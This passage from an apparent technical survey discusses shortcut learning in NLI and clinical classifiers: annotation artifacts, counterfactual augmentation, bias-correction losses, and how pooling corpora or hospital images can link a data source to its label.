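Here s_altered and s_intact are the accuracies on altered and intact text, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing.

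Deleting nouns removes much of a sentence's content but leaves cues such as "not" and "never". Without nouns, the seven prompted models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose hypotheses were written to fool strong models. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models kept 72% on MultiNLI and 24% on ANLI. The eighth prompted model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept a similar share on each corpus, but it labelled only 400 examples from each.

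The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so the researchers created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiNLI style | Accuracy, cue-free | R without nouns, MultiNLI style | R without nouns, cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
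|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", the seven models tested this way did better on the cue-free pairs. Prompted models can therefore use the same kinds of cue as fine-tuned ones. The models could not have memorised the test pairs, which were new, but they could have learned the cues from MultiNLI's training pairs or similar data, since developers often include NLI corpora in instruction tuning.

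On intact text, the models' accuracy on the cue-free pairs was 93% to 98%, only one to five points lower than on the MultiNLI-style pairs. The models seem to use cues heavily when they lack better information, but can usually do without them. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most pairs were checked by only one volunteer.

The study did not include counterexamples, so it can't show whether a prompted model follows a familiar cue when the premise contradicts it. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026), which describes an entry in a clinical-trial NLI competition, reports that prompted models tended to use simple heuristics when statements were reworded without changing their meaning. Inconsistent answers to reworded statements are a weakness, but they don't show which shortcut, if any, a model uses.

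A prompt can also include a few solved examples. *BRIDGE* found that five randomly chosen examples significantly improved performance on clinical text. But such examples could bring back some of the corpus's bias, just as extra examples made GPT-3 rely more on partial input.

General-purpose models can also get the right answer from background knowledge without using the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Without the evidence passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by AUC. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge rather than cues in the wording. In a clinical task, such a model could do well on typical patients but miss unusual details in a particular patient's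 note.

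## Adding counterexamples, and correcting bias without new data

The most direct way to weaken a shortcut is to train on more counterexamples. People or language models can write them by editing existing examples, which is called counterfactual augmentation. Other methods make the model learn more from the counterexamples already in the corpus, without adding text. If those methods work just as well, outside material isn't needed.

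### Editing a pair to change its label

In MedNLI, the premise "Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified" contradicts the hypothesis "the aorta is normal". Changing only the premise, to "Aorta is unremarkable", changes the label to entailment. A model trained on both pairs cannot label both correctly from the word "normal" alone, so it has to use the premise.

Editing the hypothesis would also change the label, but it would help less. "The aorta is abnormal" follows from the original premise, but adding this pair leaves "normal" as strongly associated with contradiction as before. It could also teach the model to associate "abnormal" with entailment.

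### Why human edits have helped so little

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs: 1,700 from SNLI and about 6,600 versions of them edited by crowd workers. The model did better on MultiNLI than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. The augmented set was less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

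The edits also seem to have strengthened the shortcut of associating "not" with contradiction. One challenge set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which misleads a model that uses this shortcut but doesn't change the right answer. The model trained on edited pairs did worse on this set than the other two models.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that an edit teaches a model to use whatever changed and ignore everything else, including useful words. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk by He (2022), illustrates this with a simple classifier that weights each word by the labels it appears with. From "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative), it learns a weight of +1 for "book" and "good" and −1 for "movie" and "boring". Adding the edited reviews "The book is not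 good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive) reduces the weights of "book" and "movie" to zero, as intended, but it does the same to "good", which now appears once with each label.

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on three types of edited test pairs.

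| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Joshi and He found that training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. When they mixed more types of edit and kept the total at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

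Edited pairs were more useful than the same number of ordinary pairs only in sets of fewer than about 2,000. Beyond that size, ordinary pairs kept adding variety, while the edits mostly repeated the same few changes. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI with the full edited set and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. BERT scored about 60% with either.

The edits also made two known biases worse. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share labelled contradiction rose from 52% to 66%. Among pairs with very high word overlap, the share labelled entailment rose from 66% to 77%. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary ones.

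Many specialist corpora fall within the size range where edits helped. The crowd workers could also change whatever they liked, so these results are weak evidence against edits that target a known shortcut. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert guidance might make such targeting possible. Variety still matters. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that a diverse set of edits reduced unintended bias in models that detect sexism and hate speech.

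### Counterexamples written by language models

Language models can make targeted edits cheaply. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, describes an automatic procedure for SNLI:

1. Score every pair of neighbouring words w for each label l, using log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).
2. Take the 20 highest-scoring word pairs and collect training examples that contain them in the hypothesis.
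3. Ask GPT-5 mini to change the label by editing the premise as little as possible, without touching the hypothesis. Entailment and contradiction swap places, and neutral examples become one or the other.
4. Ask GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each edit, and keep it only if both approve.
5. Fine-tune an already trained model on the 14,631 original examples and their edited versions, mixed with an equal number of random SNLI examples. Draw new random examples for each pass through the data, so that the model does not forget the ordinary task.

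The logarithm of the count in step 1 stops common phrases from dominating the ranking. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8.3. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, and scores about 2.2. An older measure that uses the raw count ranks "in the" first.

The table shows results for ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model. The contrast set has 468 validation examples and their edited versions, and the last column shows how often the model got both versions right.

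| Training | SNLI validation accuracy | Contrast set accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then contrast examples only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then contrast examples and random SNLI examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the in-domain loss from 5.3 points to 1.0 without lowering the contrast scores. This is evidence that much of the loss from adding counterexamples comes from how researchers train on them.

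The gain on the contrast set is harder to interpret, because the same procedure produced the training and test edits. The model may have learned to handle GPT-5 mini's style of editing, and a test on an independent challenge set would help show whether it did. The edits also leave part of the bias in place. In the contrast set, "nobody is" occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction but never with neutral, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out neutral.

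Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, allow larger changes. Their method, CoBA, works as follows:

1. A language model breaks a text into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh".
2. Several classifiers trained on the corpus identify the words that most affect their predictions. CoBA treats words that most of the classifiers rely on as genuine evidence, and words that only a minority rely on as suspect.
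3. The language model rewrites the statements that contain genuine evidence so that the label changes, and keeps those that contain suspect words.
4. The method shuffles the remaining statements, deletes a few and swaps gendered words.
5. The language model turns the statements back into ordinary text, which joins the training data.

The table below gives the results for BERT. AutoCAD is an earlier automatic editing method. The last two columns are for test examples that people had edited to change the label.

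| Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | IMDB film reviews | Edited SNLI | Edited IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 82.4 | 91.5 | 70.2 | 52.3 |
| With AutoCAD | 88.0 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| With CoBA | 90.1 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 75.8 | 87.2 |

CoBA raised both in-domain and challenge scores, but much of the in-domain gain probably has little to do with shortcuts. AugGPT, which generates new training text without targeting shortcuts, reached 90.3 on SNLI and 88.7 on MultiNLI. Jin and colleagues did not test AugGPT on the edited sets, so it is unclear how much CoBA's treatment of suspect words matters there. CoBA's MultiNLI score of 91.1 is also surprisingly high for BERT, since RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 87.4 in the multi-task experiments by Tu and colleagues.

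A more basic problem with the vote in step 2 is that CoBA treats a shortcut as genuine evidence if most of the classifiers learn it. This would probably happen with "normal" in MedNLI, since even a classifier that reads only the hypothesis can learn that cue. Researchers can add suspect words by hand, but only if they already know about them.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that models trained on film reviews rewritten by machine, with fewer restrictions, did better on most tests with data from other sources than models trained on crowd workers' minimal edits. Training on the crowd workers' edits still gave better results on test reviews that people had edited.

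### Expert checking in specialist domains

In a specialist domain, the main difficulty is getting the new labels right. Román Jaimes told the judge models to assume that anything the premise does not mention is absent. This is reasonable for photo captions but wrong for clinical notes. Under that rule, "Head CT was unremarkable" would contradict "The patient has a broken wrist", when the correct label is neutral.

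Other errors are harder for a non-expert to spot. Deleting "calcified" from the aorta premise leaves "Aorta is mildly tortuous", which still doesn't describe a normal aorta. Two judge models might make the same mistake, especially when one of them also wrote the edit. Even in general text, a human reviewer found the wrong label on 6 of 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's system had accepted.

CoBA can also drop or invent details. In one of its SNLI examples, a woman's phone call about her plans for the evening became a man's phone call "in a new car". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit fields where fine detail is essential, and they did not measure how accurately it breaks up and rebuilds texts.

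Expert checking may be feasible if the edits target one shortcut. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers need one to three minutes to edit an example by hand. MedNLI has roughly 630 contradictions that fit the "Everything Is Fine" pattern, so writing one counterexample for each would take about 10 to 31 hours. Clinicians may work more slowly than researchers editing everyday text, but checking machine-written edits should be quicker than writing them. For comparison, four clinicians spent six weeks building MedNLI.

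### Using only the original corpus

One way to correct a bias without new text is to train a second model on the shortcut alone. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, call this a bias-only model. For NLI, theirs reads only the hypothesis. During training, they multiply its probabilities (p_B) by those of the main model (p_M), and train the main model to make the combined prediction correct:

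L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ p_B(yᵢ) p_M(yᵢ) / Σₖ p_B(k) p_M(k) ]

N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label for example i, and k runs over all the labels. After training, they discard the bias-only model. Kim and Kang applied the same correction to disease names, but used word counts instead of a trained model.

Suppose the bias-only model gives "the aorta is normal" an 80% probability of contradiction and a 10% probability of each of the other two labels. If the main model still gives the three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is also 80% contradiction. The loss is then 0.22 if the correct label is contradiction and 2.30 if it is entailment. Without the bias-only model, it would be 1.10 in both cases. The main model therefore learns little from pairs where the shortcut works and much more from counterexamples.

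Their second method reduces the weight of biased examples directly:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − p_B(yᵢ))^γ log p_M(yᵢ)

With γ = 2, the setting they used, the contradiction in this example has a weight of 0.04 and the entailment has 0.81, about 20 times as much.

The next table gives accuracy on SNLI for BERT and the older InferSent network. The hard examples are those that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

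| Model | Training | All test examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 |
| BERT | combined predictions | 90.1 | 82.2 |
| BERT | reduced weights | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| InferSent | ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 |
| InferSent | combined predictions | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| InferSent | reduced weights | 73.5 | 73.1 |

BERT's in-domain accuracy fell by at most one point. Reducing the weights raised InferSent's accuracy by about 4 points on the hard examples but lowered it by almost 11 overall. Since about a third of SNLI's test examples are hard, InferSent's accuracy on the others must have fallen from about 92% to 74%. A weak model seems to have too little else to rely on without the shortcut, and the same may be true of a model trained on very little data.

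The hard examples also favour these methods. The hypothesis-only classifier gets all of them wrong, so a model can score higher on them just by avoiding the answer that the hypothesis suggests.

These methods correct only the bias that the researcher describes. A bias-only model that used hypotheses did not improve BERT's score on HANS. One that used word overlap and similar features raised it from 61.9% to 66.3% with combined predictions and to 69.3% with reduced weights, while lowering the score on MultiNLI by less than a point. The trade-off is clearer in results that He presents from a related method. As the description of the shortcut improved, F1 on HANS's non-entailed pairs rose from 36.4 to 57.7, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

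HANS may also exaggerate how much bias there is to correct. The same talk reports that BERT got only 12.9% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MultiNLI. HANS uses unusual sentence structures, so some of BERT's errors on it may come from unfamiliar grammar.

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses word counts alone to reduce the weight of training examples that contain biased words. A word is considered biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of those occurrences have the same label. The paper reports better results on adversarial data, while in-domain performance stayed good. With two equally common labels, however, this threshold would flag a quarter of the uninformative words that occur exactly three times.

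### Mixing in counterexamples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, present a method, InterpoLL, that does not require anyone to name the shortcut:

1. Train a very small model on the corpus. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as probable counterexamples, and the rest as ordinary.
2. For each ordinary example xᵢ, pick a random probable counterexample xⱼ with the same label.
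3. Mix the main model's internal representations of the two, using z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.
4. Train the model to predict the shared label from z. Leave the probable counterexamples unmixed.

In MedNLI, this could mean mixing a contradiction that contains "normal" with one that doesn't. Mixing weakens the signal from "normal" but keeps the label the same, so the model benefits from finding features that both examples share.

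Tu and colleagues' multi-task training, which adds outside labels, was tested on some of the same benchmarks as InterpoLL, so it can be compared with methods that do not add labels. The results are all for BERT, with the first two rows from Tu and colleagues and the others from Korakakis and colleagues.

| Training | Outside labels | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
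| Multi-task | yes | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary | no | 84.9 | 62.4 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Combined predictions | no | 83.8 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| InterpoLL | no | 84.6 | 75.6 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

The two sets of ordinary results are close, so the comparison is reasonably fair. InterpoLL beat multi-task training by 7 points on HANS and 11 on PAWS, and lost less than half a point in-domain. Outside labels therefore appear unnecessary for large corpora with known counterexamples. Larger models, up to a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, showed similar gains.

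Models trained with InterpoLL on two smaller corpora, RTE and MRPC, which have only a few thousand examples each, scored 2.5 to 2.7 points higher on data from other sources. This shows better transfer, but not necessarily less reliance on a shortcut.

Step 1 is the most likely weak point in a small specialist corpus, because the small model's mistakes will include mislabelled and unusually difficult examples. Korakakis and colleagues report that such models found 93% to 97% of the known counterexamples, but they don't report how many other examples the models also picked out. In a test with 5% of the training labels wrong, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MultiNLI and ordinary training scored 41.8%. This suggests that InterpoLL handles label errors better than ordinary training does. But ordinary training's score fell by 43 points, which is hard to explain when 95% of the labels were still right.

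### The case for amplifying bias

Methods that use only the original corpus need it to contain some counterexamples. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) propose testing such methods by removing the counterexamples they can identify from the training data, then evaluating only on counterexamples. They argue that balancing a corpus can never remove every bias and makes the remaining ones harder to study, so methods should be tested for robustness on data where the bias is strong. They recommend this only as a test and do not suggest deliberately collecting biased data.

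Their main version groups similar examples and treats those whose label is uncommon in their group as counterexamples. The table shows accuracy for the largest version of RoBERTa.

| Training data | MultiNLI counterexamples | QQP counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| Random subset, same size as the biased one | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Counterexamples removed | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| Removed, biased examples given less weight | 50.7 | 33.1 |
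| Removed, only ambiguous examples kept | 51.4 | 32.5 |

QQP has two labels, so a score of 31.3% is well below chance and suggests that the model was following misleading cues. Neither correction helped much. Without the counterexamples, accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by only two to four points, so a researcher looking at in-domain scores could easily miss the problem.

Restoring 20% of the removed counterexamples recovered about half the lost accuracy, and further additions helped less. For a small corpus with almost no counterexamples, even a modest number of new ones could help more than a better training method. InterpoLL is newer than this study, but it would probably have the same limit, since it needs counterexamples to mix in.

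The test does not suit small corpora. The counterexamples made up 13% to 21% of the original test sets, and Reif and Schwartz warn that this can be too few for reliable scores. At the same proportions, MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs would include about 185 to 300 counterexamples, and a corpus with 100 test documents would have about 13 to 21. Researchers could instead write extra counterexamples for the test set. Huang and colleagues still recommend this, despite their poor results with edited training data.

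## When added data bring a shortcut of their own

Adding a second corpus can weaken a misleading link between a word and a label, but it can also create a link that neither corpus had alone. If a label is more common in one corpus than in the other, a model can gain accuracy by recognising which corpus a text came from. If the corpora are too alike, however, they may contain the same artifacts.

### How pooling links source to label

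Suppose a researcher has 1,000 target texts, 80% of them positive, and adds 1,000 outside texts, 10% of them positive. A model could label every target text "positive" and every outside text "negative" without learning the task.

| Source | True label | Texts | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target | positive | 800 | positive | 800 |
| target | negative | 200 | positive | 0 |
| outside | positive | 100 | negative | 0 |
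| outside | negative | 900 | negative | 900 |

The model's accuracy is 85%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. An ordinary test would not expose the problem, because held-out texts from the same two sources have the same link.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this "confounding by provenance". Few texts name their source, but a model can often infer it from abbreviations, headings or phrasing. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe the effect of such cues with a formula:

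P(positive | cues) = Σ_s P(positive | s) × P(s | cues)

Here s is the source. If the cues make it 90% likely that a text came from the target corpus, the cues alone give it a 73% chance of being positive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), whatever the text is about.

Balancing both corpora to 50% positive removes the link between corpus and label, but it discards 1,400 of the 2,000 texts, leaving 400 target texts and 200 outside texts. The two corpora only need the same share of positive texts, though. Dropping 875 negative outside texts makes the outside corpus 80% positive, like the target corpus. This keeps every target text but only 125 outside texts.

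Reweighting keeps every text but adds no variety. A text with label y from source s gets the weight P(y)P(s)/P(y, s), which is 4.5 for a positive outside text and about 0.6 for a negative one.

The source cue is not always harmful, because a model trained on the target corpus alone would also learn that 80% of target texts are positive. The cue is harmful when the model has to classify texts from both sources, or when the share of positives in a source changes.

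### Chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effect of adding a second source on four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They treated each collection as a hospital and used nine yes/no labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding". With 12 ways to choose a first hospital and a second one to add, this gave 108 settings. In each setting, they:

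1. trained a model on the first hospital's images;
2. trained another model on images from both hospitals;
3. tested both models on held-out images from both hospitals;
4. compared the models' worst-group accuracy over four groups (images with and without the condition at each hospital).

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings, or 43%, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the team kept the number of training images the same, the share of settings with lower accuracy rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a hospital therefore came from having more images.

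To test whether the models used the hospital as a cue, the team looked at which groups gained accuracy and which lost it. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that relies on the hospital should do better on A's pneumonia cases and B's patients without pneumonia, and worse on B's pneumonia cases and A's patients without pneumonia. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 settings with losses.

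Badly placed thresholds might explain some of the losses. Median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), so many models probably missed most cases of these conditions. Adding a hospital with few cases could make a model predict disease less often everywhere, even if it did not use the hospital as a cue. But predicting disease less often would not normally raise accuracy in the groups the cue favours while lowering it in the others, so the 37 matches are good evidence that the models did use the hospital as a cue.

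The hospital was also very easy to recognise. A network given only an 8 × 8-pixel patch from the centre of each X-ray identified which of four hospitals it came from 73% of the time. The models trained to detect disease also encoded the hospital in their internal representations. A simple classifier could use these to tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the models' training data.

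Adding a hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly but often hurt with pneumonia, even though both conditions were much more common at some hospitals than others. Compton and colleagues suggest that the hospital cue is more useful to models when the disease is harder to see. For most conditions, performance also tended to drop more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original.

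Compton and colleagues point out that an earlier X-ray study found that pooling two sources raised average accuracy. That finding is compatible with their own results, because gains in large groups can raise the average even when accuracy falls in a small one.

### Why balancing did not always help

The team then balanced each pair by removing images without the condition from the hospital with the lower rate, until the two rates matched. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on one hospital. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped.

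Part of the reason is that balancing discards data. After balancing, models trained on two hospitals did worse than those trained on one in 27% of all settings, but in only 16% when the number of images was the same.

Compton and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why balancing may not remove the shortcut. Balancing makes the label independent of the source across the whole dataset, but the two can still be linked among images that look alike. Suppose a faint shadow can be either a sign of disease or a mark left by hospital B's scanner. An image with such a shadow is then more likely to show disease if it came from hospital A, even if both hospitals have the same disease rate. A model that is unsure which hospital an image came from may therefore still base its answer partly on a guess about the hospital.

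They support this by noting that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the condition for which the hospital was hardest to identify from the models' representations (93%, compared with 99%). One condition out of nine is weak evidence, so the loss of data is the better-supported explanation.

### A rule for choosing sources

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to decide which sources to add before training on them. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals from tables of measurements rather than notes, using 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each hospital. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

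Their rule works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's.
2. Average the probability it gives, over the candidate's records, that they came from the candidate. A result near 0.5 means the hospitals look alike, and a result near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the candidates with the lowest averages.

At one hospital, AUC was 0.842 with the hospital's own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Most of the hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, so 400 test patients would include only about 20 to 40 deaths, too few to be confident about differences this small.

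The rule is also only a rough guide. Across pairs of hospitals, this measure had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC from training on the other hospital's data, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. However, differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the change.

The rule also did not reliably improve accuracy for the worst-off group of patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the lowest accuracy in any demographic group from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at another. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples.

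The rule's first step could help detect a source shortcut, although the rule was not designed for that. A source shortcut can arise only if the model can distinguish the sources and the label is more common in one than in the other. A researcher could therefore check both conditions before pooling the sources.

### COVID-19 images from merged sources

The link between source and label is strongest when all the positive examples come from one source and the negative ones from another. Several early systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays used such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset from 408 COVID-19 images, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Their model did very well on held-out images but lost half its performance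 on images from Spain.

The researchers then swapped the left/right markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which, between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The swap cut the model's odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive image and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. The test covered only one pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the model used the markers.

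Balancing cannot fix a dataset if all its positive images come from one source and all its negative images come from another, because neither source has images of both classes. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods for making a model ignore the source cannot work either, because hiding the source would also hide the label.

Taking both classes from the same region did not solve the problem. A model trained on the Spanish images, which came from two separate collections within one regional hospital system, also did poorly on outside data. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, AUC fell from 0.96 on familiar sources to 0.63 on new ones when both classes came from the same hospital system. When each class came from separate sources, it fell from 1.00 to 0.38, which is worse than chance.

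### Evidence from text

Most of this evidence is not from text. X-rays carry traces of the scanner in almost every patch, while a short text may reveal little about its source. Overlapping teams at the universities of Washington and Minnesota wrote most of the text studies.

Ding and colleagues used 4,405 social-history sections from clinical notes. Of the notes from the University of Washington, 41.1% recorded drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III. The difference probably reflects how the researchers chose the notes rather than how common drug abuse was in each place.

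They trained logistic regression models on samples in which the rates were 50% and 20%, then tested them on samples with other rates. As more of the positive notes came from MIMIC-III, the models did worse. To correct this, the team gave the model the source as an extra input during training, so that it had less reason to infer the source from the words. At test time, the model averages its predictions over both possible sources:

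P(y | x) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s)

At the largest shifts towards MIMIC-III, the correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive texts above negative ones) by 0.02 to 0.06. When the original link became stronger, the correction lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02. It is therefore worth using if the rates might change, but it slightly reduces performance if they don't.

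Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three datasets that each combine two sources. They sampled the training texts so that about 80% were positive in one source and 20% in the other, and reversed the rates for testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed test. Downsampling drops texts to remove the link between source and label, and upsampling repeats texts to do the same.

| Task | Sources | Ordinary training | Upsampling | Downsampling |
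|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | two hospitals | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | emergency or planned admission | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | synthetic text or a web forum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Although downsampling would discard about 60% of the training texts here, it did at least as well as upsampling and had a higher average score than any of the more complex methods tested. Reversing the link hurt performance least for drug abuse, which the notes often state outright. This fits the X-ray results, where the hospital cue seemed to matter less for a condition that was easier to detect.

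When Tan and colleagues ranked all the texts together, average AUPRC was 0.69 with ordinary training, 0.75 with upsampling and 0.76 with downsampling. When they ranked each source's texts separately, the averages were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.73. The models ordered texts within a source about equally well, so the source cue seems mainly to have raised all the scores from one source and lowered all those from the other. If the source of a new text is known, a separate threshold for each source might correct much of this effect.

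The team did not train a model on a single source, so the study cannot show whether adding the other source did more harm than good. The team also created the link artificially. They report the balanced models' scores only for the reversed test, so it is unclear whether balancing reduced in-domain performance.

In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried a correction that leaves the language model unchanged. They trained 100 artificial prompt tokens for the task, estimated how those tokens would have to change to predict the source, and applied the opposite change. With the link between source and label reversed, GPT-2's AUPRC on hate speech was 0.656, compared with 0.453 for a simpler version of the method. When the other source had more positives in training, the scores were 0.532 and 0.497, so the benefit depended heavily on which source had more positives. GPT-2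 and BERT are both old models, so neither study shows how strongly a current model would use the source after fine-tuning.

Pooling corpora can help even when a text's source is closely linked to its label. In *Crossing the “Cookie Theft” Corpus Chasm*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) started with 156 transcripts of people describing a picture, half of them from people with dementia. They added transcripts from a long-running study in Wisconsin, including 839 from people who seemed healthy. On a combined set of these 839 and the 108 original training transcripts, a model could get about 94% right by labelling every Wisconsin transcript healthy and guessing on the rest.

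Adding Wisconsin data nevertheless improved BERT's performance on the original test. The test transcripts all came from the original corpus, where half the speakers had dementia, so recognising the source neither helped nor misled the model. The same model might do badly on Wisconsin participants who developed dementia.

Joint training in argument mining also improved results without a source shortcut, because every corpus supplied equal numbers of arguments and other sentences. But a larger source can dominate the pooled data for other reasons. *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text* reports that adding a larger set of colorectal cancer notes from another institution slightly lowered performance on one subtask, and suggests that this set outweighed the notes on other cancers.

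A model trained on pooled corpora may also retain links between keywords and labels that are peculiar to each corpus. *idSCD* (2026) proposes using these links to identify which datasets were in a model's training mixture. That could work only if some of each dataset's peculiar links survive pooling.

### Artifacts from a shared protocol

Using the same annotation guidelines for both corpora avoids conflicting labels. *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus* pooled clinical records and research articles labelled under common guidelines, and got its best results from the combined data. But on the test set of a separate clinical corpus, the pooled model's F1 was 0.10, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on the records alone. Differences in annotation caused most of the pooled model's false positives on that test set.

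Datasets written under similar guidelines can also share artifacts. The clinicians who wrote MedNLI's hypotheses had much the same task as SNLI's crowd workers. For each premise, they wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Herlihy and Rudinger found that many of MedNLI's artifacts, including its use of negation and general terms, are medical versions of those in SNLI. They suggest that people fall back on similar patterns in any domain, and that the prompts reinforce these patterns.

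Balancing labels across sources would not reveal this problem. Each premise has one hypothesis per label, so about a third of the pairs in each corpus are contradictions, and knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. Yet the word "not" can predict contradiction in both corpora. If the two were simply pooled, SNLI would make up about 98% of the pairs, so the correlations between common words and labels would come almost entirely from SNLI.

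SNLI also has artifacts that MedNLI lacks. Its entailed hypotheses tend to be short and its neutral ones long, so a model that learned from SNLI to use length would probably lose accuracy on MedNLI, and the researcher would see that something was wrong. The researcher would see no such drop if the model relied on negation, because that shortcut works on both corpora.

Following the advice to add the most similar source makes it harder for a model to use a text's source as a cue, but similar corpora are also more likely to share artifacts. Even a corpus with the same bias adds some counterexamples, though.

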